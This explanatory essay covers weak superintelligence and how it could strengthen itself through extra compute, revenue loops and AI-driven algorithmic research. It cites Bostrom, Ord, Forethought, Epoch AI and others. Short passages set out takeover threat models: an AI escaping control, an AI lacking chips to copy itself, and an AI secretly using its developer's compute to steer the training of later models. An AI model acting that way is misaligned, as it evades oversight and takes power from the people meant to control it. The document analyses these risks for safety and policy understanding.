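# How an early superintelligence could grow stronger, and whether the outcome depends on who controls it

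## What a weak superintelligence is, and why control of it might matter

A weak superintelligence is an AI system somewhat better than the best humans at most intellectual work, or about equal to them but much faster or far more numerous. A strong superintelligence can do thinking that humans could not do in practice, however fast they worked. The weak kind gets attention because it would probably come first and may not stay weak for long. AI research is intellectual work, so a system that outperforms people at it could help build its own successor. Whichever company, government or faction controlled the system during that period might end up with far more power than anyone else. If nobody could control it any longer, the AI itself might end up with that power.

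### Where the distinction comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He thought that a prisoner who could think a million times faster than the jailers would, over some years of the prisoner's own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to end in freedom. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" required more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would produce even one human insight, but added that rewiring the mind first might give a different result. This last point is important because it describes a route from weak to strong superhumanity.

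The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes weak superintelligence as an intellect with roughly the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed, and observes that once human-level AI exists, a few doublings of processor speed would be enough to produce it. In *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a draft entry for the Transhumanist FAQ, he wrote that a mind running a thousand times faster has a thousand times more thoughts in the same period, but conceded that the line between weak and strong "may, however, not be at all clear-cut". One reason is that a person with unlimited time and paper could in principle work through any computation, including those of a far superior mind. In practice this might take billions of years, so the distinction still matters for what happens this decade.

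*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster at the tasks they can do. The three forms are initially good at different things, but Bostrom held that each could eventually build the others, so they could all come to do the same work.

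The definition at the top is wider than Vinge's. It includes copies and modest improvements in quality as well as speed, because what a first superintelligence could do next depends much more on how far it outperforms people than on how it does so.

### Three test cases

A human-level mind running 100 times faster than a person would get through a century of thinking in a year, and a 40-hour working week in 24 minutes. If it equals the best people, it is a weak superintelligence by any definition. If it equals an average person, the answer is less clear, for the same reason as with the dog: an average mathematician given a century may still never find the proof. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up the outside world. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind 10,000 times faster than ours. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon,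 but a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. Drug trials and chip factories would seem slow to it too, so the advantage is largest where the work is nearly all thought.

A million human-level copies are harder to classify, and Bostrom has taken both sides on whether such a group counts as a superintelligence. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, partly because they do badly at things any individual can do, such as holding a real-time conversation. That objection is much weaker for AI copies, since one can talk while the others work. The remaining question is whether a million workers achieve much more than one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only slightly faster than one. Adding workers helps much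 only when the task can be split into parts, and the workers have to spend effort communicating.

A commenter on the same page goes much further, claiming that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably grew. Four lists of discoveries and a guess at the number of scientists are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Another commenter replied that the easy discoveries were made first, and asked whether anyone believes science would keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s, and it seems very doubtful that it would.

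AI copies might also skip the education that scientists need. As Bostrom noted, once one AI has mastered a field, others might load the result. But a million copies of one mind would share its blind spots. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, compares a world of near-identical AI systems to a farm with a single crop, where one weakness can affect everything at once. On balance, the million copies count as a weak superintelligence for work that divides well among them. AI research divides fairly well because it involves many separate experiments.

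Another case is a single better thinker working at ordinary speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, reserves that term for a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and much more intelligent in quality. A system that surpasses the best living physicist only by as much as she surpasses her colleagues falls well short of this, so it belongs with the weak kind. It is initially the least impressive of the three cases, since it adds only one excellent researcher to the world. But because it is software, its owner can copy it, run it faster and set it to work on its own design, and the distinction between the three cases then disappears. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom made the same point about an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer. It would start out as merely fast, and someone might then improve its architecture until it was strong.

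### How the AI of late 2026 compares

AI has already gone further than people had in one field, mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

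At ordinary office work, however, AI models still fall short of the standard for an employee. The research group Epoch AI gave models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded them as it would grade staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard. Models also differ in their strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the intelligence but became less useful in many ways.

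Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this pattern "jagged". Mollick's test for artificial general intelligence is whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and Mollick's answer for Fable 5.2 is "almost". A weak superintelligence must at least equal the best experts. The public models don't yet meet that higher standard, but they are close enough to make the question a practical one. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027.

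### Some vocabulary

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge quantity of text and practice tasks until its answers improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Running a model means using it after training, for instance to check a proof, and each extra copy takes up more chip capacity. Compute is the hardware and operations used to train, run and test models. A company moves compute when it switches chips from answering customers' questions to running its own experiments.

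Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of ability requires. If a new training method gets the same result in the same time with 5,000 chips instead of 10,000, efficiency has doubled. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If AI equalled the best researchers in March and was far better than them by December, the takeoff lasted nine months.

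### The argument

The idea that such a takeoff could feed itself is older than any of these terms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favoured building one, and wrote in the paper's abstract that human survival depends on doing so early. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but avoided its worst consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

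Good began with a machine far above human level. The argument about control begins lower, with a weak superintelligence, and goes like this:

1. Developers, or the system itself, can enlarge an early superintelligence with more compute and improve its design.
2. The gains can come faster than rivals and institutions respond.
3. Whoever controls the leading system, or the system itself, then gains unmatched power.
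4. Small-group control and loss of control both remove the checks that distributed power supplies.

The outcome depends heavily on how widely control is spread. Small-group control here means rule by one person or a few people whose AI systems obey them. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own aims and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Distributed power means that several actors can check one another and none can impose its will on all the others.

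The first premise is the easiest to accept, because developers already enlarge and redesign their models all the time. But each doubling of compute or research effort may improve the system less than the one before, and growth could gradually stop while the system is still weak.

People who agree about the direction of AI disagree about its speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the two questions, and it is coherent to accept the premise about direction but reject the one about speed. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for speed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He reasons that when AI speeds up AI research, capabilities may pull ahead of safety work, of deliberation inside the company and of society's ability to understand what is going on. A rival a few months behind would also face a wider gap, because more progress now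 fits into those months. But the process has delays, since training takes months and chip factories take years, and Forethought gave only about 50% odds that better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

The third premise depends on the second. At present nobody has an unmatched lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. They also reported that the best freely downloadable model was only six or seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity. These narrow gaps are the best reason to doubt the third premise, but how reassuring they are depends on how much can happen in seven months. The source of the growth also matters. Forethought expects software-driven growth to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms,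 most likely in the United States, whereas growth that has to wait for new chips and factories would give more countries a share.

The words "or the system itself" are there because a sufficiently capable AI may not remain under anyone's control. Bostrom's 2014 book compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a paper in which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" from the people who deploy it. If Aguirre is right, whoever wins a race to superintelligence may not keep the power it brings.

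Under the fourth premise, a dictator with obedient machines and a machine that obeys nobody are alike, at least as far as checks on their power are concerned. To reduce the danger of concentrated power, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It recommends doing this before the explosion starts, since afterwards it may be too late to bargain. But distribution has its own dangers. *Takeoff* points out that a single leader is a single point of failure but leaves fewer parties to bring to an agreement, while several competing developers may cut corners on safety to keep up with one another.

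## How buying more compute makes the same system stronger

Suppose a company has just trained a weak superintelligence. It can get more out of the system just by buying more chips, without any new ideas about AI design. The questions are how much stronger the extra chips could make the system, and how soon.

### Four uses for extra chips

With more compute, the company could run more copies of the system. The new copies could start work as soon as the chips are running, since a finished model needs no further training. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. An agent here is one continuous session of a model. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison,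 the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

But ten researchers rarely finish a project ten times sooner than one. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen assume that doubling the number of people working in parallel helps about as much as making the original staff work 1.6 times faster. If the same holds for AI copies, running ten times as many helps about as much as making the original copies work five times faster. Greenblatt and Mallen took the 1.6 figure from an earlier model of AI takeoff, so it is a rough guess.

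The company could instead make each copy faster. To produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the chips must read the model's internal numbers from memory. For Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion such numbers, that means moving about 500 gigabytes. One reading can serve many users at once, so operators process their requests in groups. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, with fairly short requests, the total output of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips keeps rising until about 870 people share it. Beyond that point, extra users slow everyone down without increasing total output.

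An owner who wants speed can instead run only a few copies on the rack, which makes each one faster but lowers total output. This also works immediately, but speed soon reaches a limit because each step has to wait for the one before. Epoch AI's model assumes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, even with few users, which limits a copy to about 200 steps a second. A small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead can roughly triple each copy's output. After that, more chips of the same kind do little for top speed, though better chips can help.

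Longer thinking, the third use, means letting the model write out more reasoning before it answers. The benefit comes within a single task, after minutes or days depending on the problem. An extra week can help a lot in the search for a mathematical proof, because the system can check each step and discard the bad ones, but it may add nothing if the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has run.

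Each new token also takes more computation as a model's thinking gets longer, because the model has to take account of everything it has already written. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025 could generate a total of 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of earlier text. With 128,000 tokens, sixteen times as much, the estimate fell fortyfold to 500 million. Companies already ration thinking when chips are short. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and that the head of its coding tool said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

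A larger training run for a successor is the slowest way to benefit from more compute. Forethought estimates that training alone takes about three months, and the developer first has to get the chips into place. It may also bring the largest gain, because it raises the quality of the thinking as well as the amount. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built bigger clusters of chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase equals only about 1.6 years of growth. The location of the chips also matters. A developer that rented chips in fifty scattered data centres could easily run copies of the system on them, but would find it harder to train a successor there than on the same number of chips at one site. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site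 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Chips that already exist

Hardware overhang is existing compute, beyond what a new system first runs on, that the system could start using immediately. The developer already owns some of it. If a company first runs its new system on 5% of its chips and then gives it the rest, it increases the system's compute 20 times, or by 4.3 doublings, without buying more chips. Using every chip would require the company to turn away its customers and stop its other research, so it would probably use far fewer.

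Smaller shifts of this kind are common. Scientific American reports that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant was surging. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would multiply use by about 4,000, but it suggests how quickly a laboratory can redirect its chips to its own work.

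Developers could also move compute from experiments to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went to experiments, but those experiments make the next training run worth doing, so less compute is available to move than the estimate suggests.

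No single AI developer uses most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest is used to recommend videos, run smaller companies' models and serve cloud customers. A new superintelligence could use much of this other compute if its developer could obtain it.

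Greenblatt and Mallen use the term more broadly, to include the chips that existing factories can make. They point out that a developer might show investors what its system can do, or earn enough money from it, and buy many more chips. The system wouldn't need to take part in AI research. They list this as one of several ways to reach an AI capable of taking over without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold beyond its normal trend. They think there is about a 60% chance of reaching such an AI without that expansion, provided that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. But this estimate covers all the ways together, including faster software, so it doesn't show how likely purchases are to be enough.

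They care about this because an AI-driven expansion of chip production would be easy to notice and would make the developer depend on others. If OpenAI needed ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chip factories rely on, ASML and the Netherlands could demand a say in what happened next. Buying existing chips creates fewer dependencies, but it would still be hard to do secretly on a large scale, since cloud companies would notice who was renting so much computing power.

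### How much a buyer could gain

A developer that holds 10% of the world's AI chips and acquires all the others ends up with ten times as many, which is about 3.3 doublings. It then can't buy more until factories make them.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for all software improvements together, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Estimates for the first stage of training alone are lower, from 1.5-fold to threefold a year.

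| Source of growth | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Going from 10% to 100% of the world's AI chips | 10 | 3.3 |
| One year of growth in the world's AI compute | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| One year of algorithmic progress, all software, low estimate | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| One year of algorithmic progress, all software, high estimate | 10 | 3.3 |

Buying the world's entire supply of chips would therefore strengthen the system about as much as two and a half years of growth in that supply, or one to two years of ordinary software progress. That would be a big jump if it happened in a month, but it could happen only once, because there would be no existing chips left to buy.

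Each doubling is also harder than the last. The first takes the developer from 10% of the world's AI chips to 20%, which a rich company might manage. The last full doubling, from 50% to 100%, would mean taking half of all AI chips from their other owners. Even two doublings, to 40%, seem ambitious. A developer that starts with a larger share also has less room to multiply it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could at most quadruple its holding.

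When a developer buys a larger share of the world's compute, its rivals lose what it gains. If its share rises from 10% to 40%, its own compute grows fourfold, but everyone else's share falls from 90% to 60%, so its compute relative to theirs grows sixfold. A modest purchase could therefore affect the balance of power more than it affects what the system can do.

Meanwhile, supply is still growing, though more slowly than before. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

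Capacity for running agents has grown faster than these figures suggest. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li found that it grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Raw speed is a poor guide to this capacity because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, both of which Li's comparison includes. A buyer who wants to run more copies would do better with the newest chips than with the largest number of chips.

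### The money loop

A company with a better AI can earn more from it, or persuade investors that it will. The company spends the money on compute, which it uses to improve the AI further. Economists can study this loop without assuming that the AI does any research.

Revenue from an AI can buy more training compute and data, which make the AI more capable and raise revenue further. To measure the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the percentage rise in revenue when the AI becomes 1% more capable by the percentage rise in capability when training compute and data both grow by 1%. They assume that spending on compute and data keeps pace with revenue. If the product is above 1, the loop accelerates even if algorithms don't improve.

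Suppose a model that is 1% better brings in 3% more revenue, which the developer uses to buy 3% more compute and data. If each 1% increase in compute and data makes the next model 0.2% better, that model improves by 0.6%, and each trip round the loop adds less than the one before. If each 1% increase made it 0.4% better, the gain would be 1.2% and growth would speed up. These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear what a 1% gain in capability means. But they help explain why rapid revenue growth alone doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, since the extra money also has to buy enough improvement.

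Anthropic has gone through this loop several times. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so almost 60 cents of every dollar it earned went back into computing. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

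The same quarter also shows how the loop can weaken. Nolan reports that Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This matters for takeoff because a developer that suddenly wanted far more compute would have to rely on such contracts. Anthropic has also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

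The big cloud companies are also stretching their finances. Mantell and Stewart report that the companies' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and may exceed $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that spending by five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings, and the loop would depend more on what lenders expect of AI than on what AI earns.

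Those expectations could be wrong in either direction. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew only 3.4-fold, which implies a shortage. Li and Bye raised the possibility of a glut. Selling just a fifth of the compute in their forecast at today's prices would require customers to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but on their recent trend revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A glut would hurt the companies that paid for the chips but would be very convenient for the owner of a new superintelligence, because idle chips are cheap to rent and already connected to power.

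### What stands in a buyer's way

A company might raise billions of dollars within weeks of one convincing demonstration, but the chips would take longer to arrive, because new factories take years to build and existing ones have bottlenecks. Li and Bye based their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make.

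Chipmakers could switch factories from phone chips to AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, which left room for a nearly sevenfold increase. There is probably less room now, because AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If AI's share of factory capacity is similar, full conversion would only about triple the number of AI chips.

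Electricity is a bigger constraint on adding new chips than on acquiring chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027. The power for that growth has to be generated and connected. A buyer who takes over a working data centre also gets its power supply, which is a good reason to seek existing chips first.

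Large buyers of compute can drive up its price. Cunningham and colleagues' account of a single growing firm assumes that the firm can buy more chips without making them much more expensive, which is true for small buyers. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause, although they had used only 15% to 20% of the world's compute a few months earlier. A company that tried to get half of the world's compute would push the price up much further, and sellers who understood why it was buying would presumably demand even more.

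Even so, rivals do sometimes sell computing power to each other. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 therefore added less than a third to what Anthropic had, or under 0.4 of a doubling.

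Many chips are not for sale because somebody has already reserved them. OpenAI mostly rents under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and keeps the same chips for several years. Such contracts protect a developer from being outbid and make the chips unavailable to everyone else, but they also limit the developer's ability to change its plans. Zhao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Reuters report that an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing showed at least $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which the company could not cancel. If a better kind of chip appeared next year, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of what it had already ordered.

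Eventually the largest developers will run out of other people's chips to take over. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the top two start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep up their earlier pace, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

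### Companies, states and the AI itself

So far the buyer has been a company, which needs money and willing sellers. A state can do without both, at least inside its own borders. It could take over data centres or order cloud companies to break their contracts, and it wouldn't need to make a profit. Price and prior contracts would no longer limit it, but chips and power would still be scarce.

How much a state could gain this way depends on where the chips are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the American government gave every chip in the country to a developer that held 10% of the world's total, the developer would have about seven times as much compute, or 2.8 doublings. All the AI compute in China is roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025,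 so pooling it would only let a Chinese developer match one American company. US export rules also make it hard to buy more abroad.

An AI that wanted compute for its own purposes would have a much harder time buying it. It can't legally own a data centre or sign a lease, so it would need money and people or companies to act for it, and large purchases would attract attention. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that an AI might fail to take over only because it lacked the chips to run enough copies of itself.

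They also consider an AI that never leaves the company, but uses its developer's chips without permission and might try to gain control over the training of later models. It would need no money, because the chips and power would already be there. In a large laboratory, these would also far exceed what it could hope to rent elsewhere without being noticed. A developer worried about this should therefore closely monitor what its own data centres are running.

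## How an AI that improves AI designs could speed itself up

A better design can also strengthen a system by getting more out of the chips the developer already has. A weak superintelligence could work on AI designs without buying anything, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

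### What counts as a better design

Developers can improve a model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations inside it. All the leading models use the Transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers can also improve the training method, for instance with a new way of rewarding the model for correct answers after it has learned from text. They can improve the data too, and removing duplicate text from web pages was one of the easy early gains. Finally, they can improve the "harness", the software around the model that supplies memory and tools and controls when the model checks its work. The quickest gains would probably come from the harness, because a new one can go into use the same day, while a new architecture usually needs a fresh training run.

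*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, distinguishes all of these from the "improver", the procedure that proposes, tests and selects the changes. A company might run the same tuning procedure every week and get a better medical assistant each time, without the assistant getting any better at designing AI. The loop that Good imagined needs gains that make the AI better at AI research.

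Some parts of an AI design also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still improve much more.

Algorithmic efficiency combines many of these gains in one number. Developers now need about 700 times less computing to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text than they did when it came out. Efficiency has therefore doubled about every nine months for seven years. This figure measures only text prediction, so it leaves out most of the gains from harnesses and later stages of training.

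### The standard model

Most attempts to predict the loop begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord explains how later researchers adapted it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, the speed at which A rises is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here the constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times faster. The exponent β accounts for easy ideas running out. The larger β is, the more each gain slows the search for the next one.

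Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so progress keeps slowing. Jones thought progress had avoided this slowdown because better technology also let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

With AI, better software can supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that C is the compute available to run it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

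dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ > β and slows down if λ < β.

The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the history of a field. Ord's paper instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

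Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so the second doubling takes 2.6 months and the third 2.3. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
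|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 10 months | 60 months |

A fairly small difference in r therefore separates a takeoff of a year and a half from one of five years. But even the slowest case is faster than the seven years that a similar gain took after GPT-2, because it starts with a three-month doubling time, which is about three times as fast as the historical average. So the speed of a takeoff depends on the starting pace as well as on r. Even if progress gradually slowed after AI tripled the pace of research, a developer could still see a thousandfold gain within five years.

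The result also depends on β. Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but r = 1.2 then requires λ to be 1.2, and economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take about 22 months instead of 17.

Taken literally, the 1.2 row of the table leads to infinite efficiency after 23 months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation might still be a good guide for a while, as exponential growth describes a young population well until food runs short.

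Ord also shows that progress can accelerate forever without efficiency ever becoming infinite. In the standard model, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, growth would still keep accelerating, but efficiency would be finite on every date. Nobody knows which model is more accurate, and the two could look much alike over the first few doublings.

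The model also accounts only for an increase in the number of AI researchers, not for improvements in their ability. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But it is a lower bound only if the rest of the model is right, and the model assumes that only labour and ideas limit research.

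### Estimates of the returns to research

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought published an estimate of r in 2025. They compared how often efficiency doubled with how often cumulative research effort doubled in computer vision, the field that teaches machines to recognize images. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. By the worked example's arithmetic, ten doublings would take about 30 years if r is 0.4 and less than four months if r is 3.6, so the estimate rules out very little.

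Estimates for other fields differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21), both from researchers who used broadly the same approach. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, but it covers a short period.

All of these figures assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop can already sustain itself with people still doing part of the work. They multiplied three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

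One of the three is r, which they set at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Another is how much efficiency raises capability, which they measured with Epoch AI's capabilities index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The last is how much capability raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this well, so they worked backwards and found that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

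For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

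Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. For illustration, if output rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, that would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining for most of 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

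Tadepalli objects to the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The assumption implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and can never run enough AI researchers to do them all.

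Each of the two has its own returns, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli calculated the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07.

Capability was harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the longest task that AI can complete at least half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and Tadepalli calculated from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting returns to capability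 are 3.45, far above the threshold for an explosion.

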